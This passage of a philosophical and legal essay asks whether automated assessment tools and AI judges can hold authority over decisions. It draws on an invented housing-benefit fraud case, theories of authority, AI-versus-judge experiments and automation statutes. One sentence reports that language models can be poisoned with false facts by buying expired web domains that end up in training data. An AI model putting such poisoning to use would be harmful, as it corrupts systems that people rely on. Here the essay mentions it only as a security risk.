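# Can an automated assessment of evidence supply the authority for a decision?

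## Authority, evidence and the steps of a decision

An assessment tool is software that weighs evidence or estimates a risk and returns a score, classification, finding or recommendation. Governments use such tools to allocate welfare and health care and to inform decisions on pre-trial detention, and companies use them to judge creditworthiness and price insurance (Lazar 2022, *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*). Much of the research is about whether the tools are accurate and treat people fairly. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, point out that researchers have given far less attention to why the people who control a tool are entitled to make such decisions about others at all.

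In an invented case, a woman receives a monthly housing benefit. The benefits agency runs a tool that compares her claim with bank records, the address register and the agency's own past cases, and the tool puts the probability that her claim is fraudulent at 0.7. Her payment then stops. If the tool is accurate, about seven in ten claims with that score are fraudulent and three are honest, and the score does not show which kind hers is. It is also hard to tell from this description who decided to stop the payment, or whether anybody did.

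### From evidence to a stopped payment

Part of the difficulty is that "the decision" covers several steps, and software can enter at any of them.

1. Gathering evidence. Somebody picks the records that bear on the claim. A tool can do the collecting, by pulling bank statements or noticing that two claimants share a phone number. A landlord's letter that sits in a paper file and never reaches the tool cannot affect the score.
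2. Assessing it. The records become a judgement about the claim. The 0.7 belongs here. A caseworker who reads the file and concludes that the claim looks bad is doing the same job with less arithmetic.
3. Setting a threshold. The agency fixes the score at which it will act, say 0.6. A tool can propose the figure, for instance by working out which cut-off would have saved the most money on past cases, though somebody must first have chosen saving money as the aim.
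4. Deciding. Someone concludes that this payment, to this claimant, should stop. Software can put a rule in the place of that conclusion: at 0.6 or above, stop.
5. Authorising. A formal act changes the claimant's legal position, so that money the agency owed her yesterday is money it does not have to pay today. A program can write the notice and send it out under the agency's name. Whether the notice then has any legal force depends on the law.
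6. Carrying out. The money does not arrive. Payment software does this part in any case.

Deciding and authorising usually happen together, so people seldom notice that they are separate. A junior caseworker may conclude that a payment should stop when only her supervisor can order it. A fault in the payment software can also stop the money without anyone deciding or authorising anything. The fault leaves the claimant just as short of rent as an official order would, but the agency still owes her the money, and nobody would describe the fault as a decision against her. If the automated assessment's output of 0.7 triggers the stop directly, it is fair to ask whether the claimant's situation is like the one created by an official order or the one created by a fault.

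The agency can also use the same score either to support a decision or to automate it. Suppose a caseworker sees the 0.7 beside the rest of the file, phones the claimant, hears that she moved flats in March, and makes up his own mind. This is decision support, in which the output is one input for a person who makes the decision. Suppose instead that the software compares 0.7 with 0.6, stops the payment and posts the letter, and no employee looks at the case unless the claimant complains. This is an automated decision, which takes effect without meaningful human involvement in the individual case.

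Many offices would choose something in between and ask for sign-off, where a person approves the output before it takes effect. The term specifies when that person acts but very little about what they do. A caseworker might reopen the file before approving, which is close to decision support, or might approve two hundred stops in a morning, possibly without checking any of them.

Writers differ on where to draw the line between automating a decision and supporting one. Stone and Mittelstadt count anything that automates decisions about people "either wholly or in part" as an automated decision system, and their examples include pre-trial detention. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, describes software as supporting the decisions of judges who consult models on bail and parole. Both descriptions can fit the same case, so the label alone does not show how much the judge did.

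### Being right and being in charge

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of authority. People have epistemic authority when others have reason to believe what they say because they are likely to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) calls this "theoretical authority" and gives the example of a doctor's diagnosis. Practical authority is the standing to settle what others must do or may have, so that the decision binds because the right person or body made it. When a state sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, drivers acquire a duty to keep to it, and they would have had a duty to keep to 50 if the state had chosen that instead. Most theorists call such reasons for acting content-independent, because they come from the source and form of the directive rather than from what it requires.

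A tool with a good record plausibly has some epistemic authority, or at least can be relied on as if it did. A caseworker who sees a score of 0.7 has reason to think the claim is probably fraudulent. But the claimant's entitlement does not change with anyone's beliefs. A neighbour who watched her forge the lease would know more about the claim than the agency does, even with the tool, yet she could only report what she saw, not stop the payment. An official who does have the power to suspend payments might misread the file and suspend an honest claimant's. That claimant would have excellent grounds for an appeal, but the suspension may well stand until someone overturns it.

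Estlund's *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. He grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at telling which, but he denies that their authority follows from their expertise. He asks the expert, "what makes you boss?" In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), a reply to a critic, he accepts that there can be legitimate bosses and that a ruling majority bosses people as surely as a panel of economists would. He objects only to treating expertise as if it already made someone a legitimate boss.

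Private life has many such cases. Stone and Mittelstadt ask the reader to imagine being a gifted and conscientious investor whose friend spends on impulse and likes to gamble. You would manage the friend's finances better than the friend does, and with real concern for the friend's welfare, but you are still not entitled to do so.

The inference from reliability to authority still has defenders. Joseph Raz holds, roughly, that an authority is normally justified when people act better on their own reasons by following it than by judging for themselves. On that view, reliability goes much further towards establishing authority. In the debate about Raz, *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* (Star and Delmas, 2011) discusses Stephen Darwall's example of an alarm clock that plays a recorded voice ordering the sleeper out of bed. It may be good for her to treat the voice as binding, but Darwall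 denies that this gives the clock authority over her, since it has no standing to give orders and cannot hold her to account if she goes back to sleep. He thinks the same would be true of a person hired to stand by the bed and give the order.

Star and Delmas disagree. If a man hires a life coach who knows what is good for him, they argue, the coach's order to get up at seven gives him a binding reason to get up, whether or not anyone may blame him for staying in bed. They see no reason why a clock could not also have practical authority, in the most general sense of the term. Neither side's example is much like the benefits case. The sleeper and the man with the coach gain from obeying, whereas the claimant loses her rent money because of a score that serves the agency. So a view about the authority of alarm clocks doesn't settle the harder question of whether the score has authority over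 the claimant.

### Mandates

Star and Delmas compare the hired coach with a stranger who has secretly collected accurate information about you and turns up with life-changing instructions. Many people would say the stranger has no authority, however good his information. Star and Delmas explain this by trust, since you have good grounds to rely on the coach and none to rely on the stranger. Someone who sides with Darwall would instead point to the hiring. The hiring is a mandate, meaning the law, appointment, contract or consent that gives a particular decision-maker the power to decide.

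The word "particular" is important in that definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Lea Brilmayer's example of a board meeting. The chair proposes a date for the next meeting and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so the board has agreed. Then a window washer swings in and makes the same proposal, but this time the board's silence doesn't count as agreement. Mandates are also limited in scope. A manager can tell employees which tasks to do, but that power might not cover dangerous or immoral tasks. A benefits agency might have the power to suspend a payment on suspicion but not to empty the claimant's savings account, even on overwhelming evidence.

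Lazar thinks a mandate cannot be secret. He imagines a town that decides to appoint a hundred special constables to deal with litter. A computer picks them at random and notifies each one directly, and nobody keeps a record. The next day a constable orders you to pick up a wrapper that you did not drop, and he has no way to show that he is a constable. Lazar concludes that the town tried to grant authority and failed. If he is right, a claimant who cannot find out who had the power to stop her payment has a complaint even if someone in the agency did have that power.

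A tool can also bring in people who have no mandate. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that a lender or an insurer with existing legal powers will often need no new authorisation to use software. But they think a new relationship arises, and needs its own justification, when the software changes the power or adds a party to it. Their example is COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool that informs US decisions on pre-trial detention. They think it gave its maker, Northpointe, some of the influence over detention that the state used to hold. Lazar observes that Northpointe's chief executive could tell the engineers to favour one understanding of fairness over another and so affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions. Similarly, the firm behind the imaginary benefits tool, which the claimant has never heard of, chose the past cases from which the tool learned what fraud looks like.

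### Legitimacy and the belief in it

Legitimacy means that a decision-maker is morally entitled to the power it exercises. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that it is entitled to that power, which researchers measure with surveys and experiments. Social scientists often use "legitimacy" to mean this belief, and Max Weber's account of legitimacy in this sense is influential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* classifies this usage as descriptive because it concerns what people think about political authority.

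Whether people accept a decision doesn't show whether anyone had the authority to make it. The claimant may be furious with an agency that had the right to suspend her payment, or she may accept a suspension that nobody had the power to order. Stone and Mittelstadt mention Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which were all in good standing until their misconduct came out. They expect automated systems to mislead the public more than most institutions do, because people stop re-examining whatever has become part of daily life, numbers look objective, and firms keep the workings private. They still think public belief matters, because a system that people reject will not last long and the threat of rejection can push its owners to behave better.

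In *On Estlund's democratic authority*, Enoch draws a finer distinction between a state's permission to issue and enforce commands and its power to create duties. Stopping a benefit payment mostly requires the permission, since the claimant does not have to do anything for the payment to stop. An order to repay last year's benefit would also require the power to create duties, because it purports to oblige her to pay.

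### Who, how and what

Lazar uses "power" to mean the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same in return. He asks who holds power, how they use it, and what they use it for. Stone and Mittelstadt apply these questions to automated decisions.

The "who" question is why Magistrate Smith, and not Joe, may decide your bail conditions. In the benefits case, it is what gives the caseworker, the agency or the software firm any power over this woman's rent, and the answer may differ for each. The "how" question is about the way they use that power, including whether the woman got notice and a chance to see the evidence and reply to it, and whether the agency would have treated the next claimant with the same records in the same way. Stone and Mittelstadt put accuracy, fairness and efficiency under this heading. The "what" question is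 about ends. Keeping public money from fraudsters is an acceptable end, but reducing the number of claimants by frightening honest people away would not be.

Authors use these labels differently, which causes confusion. Lazar uses "authority" for the "who" question and "legitimacy" for the "how" question. He notes in *Governing the Algorithmic City* that most political philosophers use "legitimacy" for the "who" question, as Stone and Mittelstadt do.

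These authors agree in substance that showing how power is used and what it is used for, even when both are good, does not settle who has the right to use it. Lazar finds the rulings of the Facebook Oversight Board, which reviews the platform's decisions on content, often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but he thinks it lacks authority to govern because it exists by the company's unilateral choice. Stone and Mittelstadt add that an illegitimate ruler can sometimes be justified in using power. The apartheid government had no right to rule South Africa, yet preventing murder was reason enough to let it enforce the law against murder, though doing so did not make the regime more legitimate. Other philosophers, including Raz and Richard Arneson, reject this separation and hold that power needs no further claim to authority if it achieves the right ends at least as well as any feasible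 alternative.

Four answers to the claimant are in play.

- Reliable assessment is enough: if the tool judges fraud better than any available official, that is what entitles the agency to let its output stop the payment.
- Law or consent can give a tool authority: accuracy alone confers no power, but a statute, a contract or the claimant's own agreement can make the tool's output binding.
- Some decisions need a human decision-maker: for certain decisions, perhaps including this one, neither accuracy nor a statute can make up for the absence of a person who decides.
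- The tool advises and a person decides: the 0.7 is evidence, and the power to stop the payment stays with an official who weighs it and answers for the result.

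## The view that reliable assessment is enough

Suppose the benefits agency compares its tool with its caseworkers on 1,000 claims, and the tool gets 900 right while the caseworkers get 800 right. If the agency leaves the decisions with the caseworkers, it gets 100 more claims wrong, and some honest people lose their rent money as a result. Anyone who wants to keep the caseworkers in charge owes those people an explanation. The view that reliable assessment is enough appeals mainly because it would avoid these errors, and that appeal doesn't depend on enthusiasm for technology.

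The bolder version of this view is that a tool's output binds people simply because the tool is reliable, whether or not anyone has appointed it. A more modest version is that reliability is all a legislature should require before it appoints a tool. Joseph Raz's theory of authority offers the best way to argue for the bolder claim, and the legal scholar Eugene Volokh has argued for something close to the modest one.

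### Raz's service conception

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how anyone could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, treats an authority as serving the people it directs. He set out its three theses in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), using the example of an arbitrator whom two people ask to settle a dispute.

The dependence thesis holds that an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. An arbitrator settling a dispute over a loan should consider what the two people promised and paid, and ignore which result would bring the arbitrator more business. These reasons needn't be selfish. Raz mentions military commanders, who should often put the defence of the country above the interests of their soldiers. So a decision to stop the claimant's payment could satisfy the thesis even though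 it hurts her, because she has a reason not to take public money that the law reserves for others. A score built from bank records and the address register at least concerns whether she qualifies. If the agency had tuned its tool to find the claimants least likely to appeal, the score would depend on something that gives her no reason to go without the money.

According to the pre-emption thesis, once the arbitrator has ruled, the two people should act on the ruling and stop weighing the considerations that the arbitrator has already weighed. The ruling replaces those considerations, and weighing it alongside them would count them twice. Simple arithmetic supports this. If a caseworker overrules the tool every time he disagrees with it, he always ends up with his own answer, so he gets the same 800 out of 1,000 claims right as he would without the tool. To do better, he has to follow the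 tool in at least some cases where he thinks it is wrong.

The caseworker doesn't have to follow the tool's output blindly. The output can only replace the considerations that went into it, so a landlord's letter that never reached the tool still counts. Raz also separates clear mistakes from large ones. If exactly one of thirty numbers has a decimal fraction, you can tell that a whole-number total is wrong without adding them up. A total that is off by several thousand may be much harder to catch. Raz leaves open whether a clear mistake cancels a directive's authority. If it does, a caseworker could reject a score the software computed from another woman's bank records without reassessing the whole claim.

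Raz's normal justification thesis gives his usual condition for having authority, which is that you would follow your own reasons better by treating the directives as binding than by judging for yourself. A reliable tool seems to satisfy this condition, since the condition compares results. The thesis also implies that authority varies by person and subject. Raz accepts that a government might have authority over most people on the safety of medicines but none over an expert pharmacologist, and none over a villager about the river he has lived beside all his life.

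Raz adds an independence condition, under which someone who meets the normal justification thesis has authority only over matters where it is better to get the answer right than to decide for yourself. Many matters fail that condition. For example, a service that predicted happy marriages very accurately would not gain authority over whom you marry, because part of the value of the choice is that you make it.

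If a tool outperforms the officials, there is a good case on Raz's theory that its output binds the caseworker. He has reason to pay the people who qualify and refuse those who don't, and he would do both more reliably by following the tool. It also matters little whether he can express himself through his decisions on housing claims.

It does much worse against the claimant. She knows where she lives and whether she forged her lease. If she is honest, accepting a 0.7 probability that she is a fraud would not bring her closer to the truth, so she is in the same position with the tool as the villager is with the government on the subject of his river. A defender of Raz could reply that she also has reasons to support a fair system of public benefits, and that she serves those reasons better by accepting the agency's decisions, mistakes included, than if all claimants judged their own cases.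 She would then have reason to accept a decision she knows is mistaken, at least until an appeal. That reply seems right up to a point, but it makes the agency the authority and the tool only part of how the agency decides.

### Volokh's persuasion test

*Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh 2019) starts from the principle that we should judge competence by whether the output is what we need, whether or not the process that produced it counts as "reasoning". Volokh's test is named after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. The machine competes against, for example, ten average performers in a field on ten tasks, and ten experts mark the results without knowing who produced them. The machine passes if it does at least as well as the average human.

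The average must come from the people the machine would replace. Volokh would compare a machine proposed for a trial court with ordinary trial judges, and one proposed for the Supreme Court with experienced appellate judges. He also wants errors weighted by seriousness, because a court interpreter who turns "I didn't do it" into "I did it" does more harm than one who muddles a few tenses.

Legal judgments are harder to mark than translations because lawyers often disagree about the right answer. Volokh therefore proposes persuasion as the standard for questions of law and for applying law to facts. He imagines software that can already write briefs good enough to beat human lawyers. To turn it into a judge, its makers would have it write the best argument for each possible result, and they would add a component that picks the most persuasive one. If the expert readers find the winning argument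 convincing, they have concluded that the result is correct. He would not accept a machine that gave results without explanations.

He then describes what he calls the AI promotion, in which courts would use software first as an interpreter, then to draft opinions on a judge's instructions, then to recommend results, and finally to decide cases once its recommendations were trusted enough. Law firms and courts promote people in much the same way. He also expects AI judges to be cheaper and quicker, which would mainly help people who can't afford a long case.

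Volokh also says that the change would probably require amendments to the federal and state constitutions. Winning the competition gives the people who can appoint judges a strong reason to appoint the program, but it doesn't make the program a judge. Someone could therefore accept every step of his argument and still hold that all of the program's authority comes from the appointment.

Even for that purpose, the persuasion test covers only part of what courts and agencies do. Volokh treats fact-finding separately and says it needs a different test. The housing claim is mostly a question of fact. Ten retired judges could all agree with a superb opinion that justifies stopping the payment because the lease was forged, even if the lease was in fact genuine.

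Much also depends on how carefully the readers read. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes an experiment in which large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, attempted the qualifying exam for the Polish appeal body that hears disputes over public contracts. The models' factual correctness averaged 72%, but the accuracy of their legal reasoning was below 40%. Their written judgments named the wrong judicial panels and cited a provision that does not exist. One examiner remarked that a judgment "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Another language model also graded the answers, and its marks differed substantially from the human ones. The examiners did catch the errors, as Volokh's panel is meant to do, but they were reading an exam, and a busy court might not read its thousandth draft with the same attention.

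Ignoring how a system reaches its assessments is controversial too. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects that even a perfect prediction of a good judge's decision would come from correlations in legal texts. A more political objection is that people can't see how such systems work, and that nobody may rule people by means those people can't inspect. John Danaher made an influential argument of this kind against "algocracy", or rule by algorithm.

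Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, objects that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads to breaches of the public's rights and of the duties rulers owe the public. He argues that algorithmic decision-makers seem not to be subject to those duties and rights in the relevant sense, so the standards people use for human rulers don't apply to them with quite the same force.

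If Volkov is right, the fact that nobody can see inside a reliable tool is not a complete objection to it. But he does not conclude that rule by algorithm is legitimate, and he says its critics need to develop new grounds. His argument is weaker where an institution uses the tool. Software may be unable to owe the claimant an explanation, but the benefits agency can owe one, and it keeps its duties when it buys a program.

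### Language models against federal judges

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran have run the best-known comparisons between current machines and real judges. Both comparisons reuse experiments that other researchers designed for people.

The earlier experiment comes from Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*. They gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international war crimes tribunal, with small alterations. They varied whether a precedent, which they describe as weak, supported the lower court's decision, and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o. (They count 31 judges.)

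Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment as the judges resembled GPT-4o. Tech.co's *Study: AI Judges Influenced by Legal Precedent, Not Sympathy* reports that GPT-4o followed precedent in over 90% of its decisions and the students in 85%. Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they told it outright to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts and then dismissed them as legally irrelevant, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the language model Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited.

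Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, uses a more ordinary dispute. In the original version, reported in *Law Matters*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case that required choosing which state's law applied. In Wyoming, a firm rule pointed to the state where the accident happened, while in South Dakota a looser standard favored the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. According to a French account of the follow-up, *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where both parties lived. They also varied the places involved and which party seemed more sympathetic.

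Posner and Saran gave this case to GPT-5. The Czech trade magazine Computertrends reports in *AI jako soudce* that GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in 100% of cases, against 52% for the judges. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92%, o4-mini 79% and Llama 4 Maverick 75%, while Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 got half of the cases right. Sympathy had no detectable effect on GPT-5 or, this time, on the judges.

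The gap between GPT-5's 100% and the judges' 52% combines two kinds of case. Klerman and Spamann (2024) report that the judges followed the law about 77% of the time under Wyoming's firm rule and less than half the time under South Dakota's standard. A standard gives judges some discretion, and Posner and Saran stress that a judge who departs from the expected answer under one may be deliberately trying to avoid an unjust result. The comparison under the firm rule is therefore fairer. There, GPT-5 was right every time and the judges were wrong in nearly a quarter of cases. That difference is still large, and attempts to avoid unjust results are unlikely to explain all of it.

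The war crimes case is harder to score. It tested what influenced the decision, and a decision-maker who gives a weak precedent a lot of weight is not obviously better than one who gives it little. Posner and Saran say that whether GPT-4o was the better or the worse judge may depend less on progress in AI than on old disputes about what judging is. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a 2026 lecture in which Posner returned to this question. Since law students also apply the law rigidly, he asked his audience whether they would want students as judges.

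For many benefits claims, an automated assessment of the evidence might supply enough authority for a decision. A claimant who meets every condition in the regulations wants an official who applies them regardless of whether she is likeable. Posner and Saran doubt that we want strict application in many cases, but routine entitlements are surely among the better candidates for it.

In both experiments, though, the judges and the models received the facts in a file. Neither had to find out where the car crashed or whether a witness was lying. A model could apply the law perfectly to settled facts and still be poor at judging which facts to believe, which is nearly all a fraud tool does.

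The law also doesn't answer some questions, and people disagree about what counts as a correct answer to them. Christoph Engel, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Alison Kim gave models and human subjects trolley problems and similar dilemmas (abstract quoted in Roth 2026, *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs*). GPT-4 consistently chose the best overall outcome and essentially ignored an instruction to decide by moral duties instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the human answers. Researchers can measure how far a model departs from public opinion on such a question, but the departure is an error only if the public is right. Posner would have a person decide really close calls for a different reason: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

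### Being right and being the boss

Better tools will resolve many of these doubts. In the follow-up alone, scores range from 50% to 100%, so an argument should not depend on the mistakes of a particular model. The more lasting objection is that even if the tool is right, this does not explain why it should have authority over the decision.

Estlund puts this question to the expert, and he thinks a good track record is not a sufficient answer. People can reasonably disagree about who the experts are, and he holds that nobody has authority over others without a justification that every qualified point of view could accept. On this view, the tool's supporters would have to show, in terms that the claimant could not reasonably reject, that the tool is better.

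Stone and Mittelstadt show the same gap without any theory, using the example of the friend with bad money habits. They add that being good at picking the fastest supermarket queue doesn't entitle you to choose queues for other people. In their view, someone who relies on accuracy to justify power has not answered the affected person's moral complaint. They find this mistake in much of the literature on automated decisions, where writers argue about whether systems are accurate, efficient or expert enough to be legitimate, as if a good enough system would be entitled to its power.

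Two philosophers of law have made the objection directly to Raz. In *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right to Tell Me What to Do* (2007), Kenneth Einar Himma argues that you may be foolish to ignore my instructions if you would do better by following them, but it doesn't follow that I have any right to issue them. Scott Hershovitz argues in *The Role of Authority* (2011) that being able to do what authorities do is not enough to make someone an authority. In his view, people have authority through roles, such as parent or teacher, and we have to ask whether the practice containing the role is justified. He had earlier argued that the authority of democratic governments depends partly on how they reach their decisions, which Raz's normal justification thesis leaves out.

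Suppose, in the benefits case, that a foreign firm obtains leaked copies of the agency's files and runs better software on them. The firm's tool gets 950 claims in 1,000 right, and the agency's gets 900. If reliability were enough for authority, the firm's output would outrank the agency's until the agency installed a more accurate version of its own tool. Nobody thinks that the power to stop housing benefit depends on whose software is more accurate, and the firm has at most evidence about the claims.

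### Knowing that a tool qualifies

Even people who accept Raz's theory face a further difficulty, because Raz thinks that the subjects of an authority must be able to know that it is legitimate. An authority helps people act better only if they can tell which directives to follow, and someone who picks the right authority by luck isn't reliably following reason.

For a fraud tool, that knowledge is hard to get. The agency learns the truth only about the claims it investigates. If it stops 1,000 payments and 600 people never appeal, it may record 600 confirmed frauds, even though some of those people were honest and found the paperwork too daunting. The figure of 900 correct claims would then be based partly on the tool's own output.

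A tool can also be more accurate overall but worse for one group. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 claimants had recently moved house. The tool might get 40 of those claims right and 860 of the other 900, while the caseworkers get 80 of the movers' claims right and 720 of the rest. The totals are still 900 for the tool and 800 for the caseworkers, but a caseworker who defers to the tool on the movers makes three times as many mistakes about them. On Raz's account, authority can hold for some decisions and not others, so the tool would have no authority over the caseworker on the movers' claims, and he couldn't learn this from the totals.

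The record may not predict future performance either. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* describes a panel where one speaker cited work by Google researchers on planting false facts in language models. Someone could do this by spending as little as $60 on expired web domains whose contents end up in the training data. Volokh considers hacking and the exploitation of glitches the main practical concern about AI judges, and he makes his proposal conditional on adequate protection against them.

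This knowledge is still possible. The claimant wouldn't have to test the software herself if she had good grounds to trust those who did, just as patients aren't expected to rerun drug trials. A blind competition like Volokh's could provide those grounds if it had results for each kind of claim and an independent way of establishing the facts. But the agency would have to be able to fail the test, and somebody would need the power to demand it and to withdraw the tool afterwards.

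### What Raz's defenders can keep

Raz's defenders have a good answer to the example of the friend's finances. Within limits, it is plausibly better to run your own financial life than to have someone else run it well. The independence condition therefore already denies you authority over your friend's money, so the example doesn't refute the theory. But the same condition gives the claimant little protection, because nobody thought that she should decide for herself whether she qualifies for public money.

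They can also deal with the firm abroad. Raz holds that political authorities need actual power over the people they govern, since an authority that nobody follows can't coordinate anything or help anyone. The agency has that power and the firm doesn't. This gives the right result, but it relies on a condition unrelated to the quality of the assessment. And if the firm hacked the payment system and actually began stopping payments, most people would say it had seized the agency's power, even if its decisions were excellent.

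The reply to Himma and Hershovitz is that perhaps authority doesn't need a right to be obeyed, and it is enough that the subject has a binding reason to comply. Star and Delmas said something like this about the life coach. This reply does little to justify the stopped payment, because stopping it doesn't require the claimant to comply with anything.

The bolder claim therefore fails for decisions like this one, but much of Raz's theory still holds as an account of how officials should treat a tool. A caseworker with solid evidence that the tool judges this kind of claim better than he does has reason to follow it, even when he reads the file differently. The modest claim also keeps much of its force. A minister who can choose between the caseworkers and the tool, and chooses the caseworkers out of habit, is responsible for the extra 100 mistakes.

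Reliability can also matter to authority without being its source. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that a grant of power can limit how and for what purpose its holder may use it, and that a decision outside those limits is illegitimate. If the law lets the agency suspend payments only on an accurate assessment, the agency has no authority for suspensions based on a tool it knows to be unreliable.

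## The view that law or consent can give a tool authority

A decision can bind people even if nobody thinks it is especially likely to be right. When two candidates for the UK Parliament tie, the returning officer draws lots, and the winner of the draw takes the seat. Election law makes the draw decisive, even though drawing lots does nothing to find the better candidate.

On the view that law or consent can give a tool authority, an assessment tool's output is binding when a valid law or agreement makes it so. Suppose a statute makes a fraud score of 0.6 or above enough to suspend a housing benefit. If the legislature had the power to pass that statute, a claimant's score of 0.7 suspends her payment. Two companies could likewise sign a contract to accept a program's ruling on their dispute. In both cases, the authority stays with the legislature or the companies rather than passing to the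 software, and they can later choose to exercise it differently.

This view easily explains why the foreign firm with the leaked files has no authority, since nobody gave the firm any power over housing benefit. But because the view derives authority from a law or agreement, a defender has to show that the law or agreement does grant the power, that its makers were free to grant it, and why the claimant should accept their decision.

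### Statutes that treat computer output as a decision

Section 2 of the UK's *Social Security Act 1998* expressly allows an officer, or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible", to make social security decisions for the Secretary of State. If a contractor may make a decision, so may the contractor's computer. Parliament has since extended the section to newer benefits, including universal credit. The section has no accuracy requirement, and no exception for refusals or for decisions that call for judgement.

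The law requires someone to be responsible for the computer's operation, which is less than being responsible for the decision. An officer could keep the system running for years without opening a claimant's file.

The department that runs most UK benefits doesn't claim to use the full power. According to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report by the law reform charity JUSTICE, the department says it makes no automated decisions and only automates rule-based processing steps. JUSTICE replies that the automation still causes significant errors in many cases, and that a lack of transparency about the algorithms makes those errors hard to explain.

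Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act 1958 lets the Minister arrange for computer programs to make any decision that migration law allows or requires the Minister to make. Parliament added the section in 2001, according to LSJ's *Computer says no*. The programs must be under the Minister's control, and the law treats their decisions as the Minister's own. If a program malfunctions, a companion section lets the Minister replace its decision, but only with one more favourable to the applicant. In 2012 a senator asked what authority the immigration department had for SkillSelect, a program that invites skilled workers to apply for visas. The department's answer, in the Parliament of Australia's *Question Taken on Notice* (2012), was that the invitations were made under the Minister's own power to issue them.

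Dozens of other Australian laws contain similar clauses. Section 101B of the *National Health Act 1953* lets the Minister arrange for a program to take the Minister's administrative actions, but gives control of the program to the Secretary, the civil servant who heads the department.

German law is narrower. Since 2017, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority issue a fully automated decision only if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice about what to do once the facts are clear, such as whether to waive a late fee. A margin of assessment is leeway in judging whether a vague legal term fits the facts, such as whether a candidate is "suitable" for a post. Deciding whether a household's income exceeds a fixed limit involves neither.

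That exclusion doesn't protect a benefits claimant whose case depends on suspicion, because social benefits fall under a separate German rule, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code, which doesn't exclude discretion. It allows a fully automated decision if there is no reason for an official to handle the case. The authority must also take account of relevant facts that the claimant supplies and the automatic process would miss, so it would have to consider the landlord's letter in the paper file.

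A law under which an agency *may* suspend a payment shows why discretion is excluded. The legislature has asked somebody to consider whether a suspension is right in each case, and a rule fixed in advance skips that step. Lawyers call this fettering a discretion. An Australian parliamentary committee raised the same worry about new regulations on visas and biosecurity, warning that automation can apply predetermined criteria inflexibly where each case should be decided on its merits (quoted in HRcareer's *Automated concern raised*). In the UK, Counsel's *Good decision making* warns that automation without human oversight may amount to unlawful fettering or unlawful delegation. Listing a computer among the permitted decision-makers in a statute resolves the delegation problem. It less clearly resolves the fettering problem, since permission to use a computer isn't obviously permission to stop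 considering individual cases.

### Automatic approval, human refusal

Legislators can also let software approve applications but leave refusals to officials. The EU does this in ETIAS, its travel authorisation system for visitors from countries whose citizens don't need a visa. Software compares a traveller's answers on an online form with EU, Europol and Interpol databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. If there are no hits, the system issues the authorisation automatically. If there is a hit, staff at a central unit check whether it concerns this traveller. If it does, or if doubt remains, officials in a member state examine the application and decide. The regulation forbids them to refuse automatically because of a hit on the risk indicators. Under the EU's 2025 timetable, the system starts in the last quarter of 2026, with a transitional period of at least six months.

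Australia's visa system follows the same pattern. The Department of Home Affairs told The Koala News that it has used computer-assisted processing for more than 20 years, including for decisions to grant student visas, but that an officer always makes a decision to refuse (*Home Affairs confirms computer assisted processing used in student visa system*).

This difference is defensible because applicants who are refused need reasons and someone to argue with, which successful applicants rarely do. An ETIAS authorisation is also provisional, because a border guard can still refuse entry.

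The argument is weaker when an approval affects other people. If a program licenses a care home that should never have opened, the residents suffer for it, though they didn't apply for anything. So the difference is principled only where the applicant has the most to lose. Even then, a hit harms the applicant before anyone refuses the application. One traveller gets her authorisation within minutes, while another, with the same history except for a match on a risk indicator, may wait days, or weeks if officials want an interview. For some hits, such as an alert that bars the traveller from entry, the official has little left to decide once the traveller's identity is certain.

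An agency that copied ETIAS could let its software approve housing claims but not stop payments. Stopping a payment is in effect a refusal, and a harsher one for someone who has already budgeted for the money.

### Whether a decision needs a mental process

Where no statute covers the software, a court may have to work out whether its output is a decision. Mr Pintarich, an Australian taxpayer, owed about A$1.16 million for 2010 to 2013, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, according to HWL Ebsworth's *The ATO and when a Decision is not a Decision* (2018). He asked the tax office to waive the interest. An official keyed details into a template, and on 8 December 2014 the office sent the resulting letter, which the official had not read. It appeared to accept a lump sum, payable by 30 January 2015, in full settlement of both the tax and the interest. The tax office later waived only part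 of the interest. Pintarich argued that the letter had already waived all of it, so the office no longer had the power to decide otherwise.

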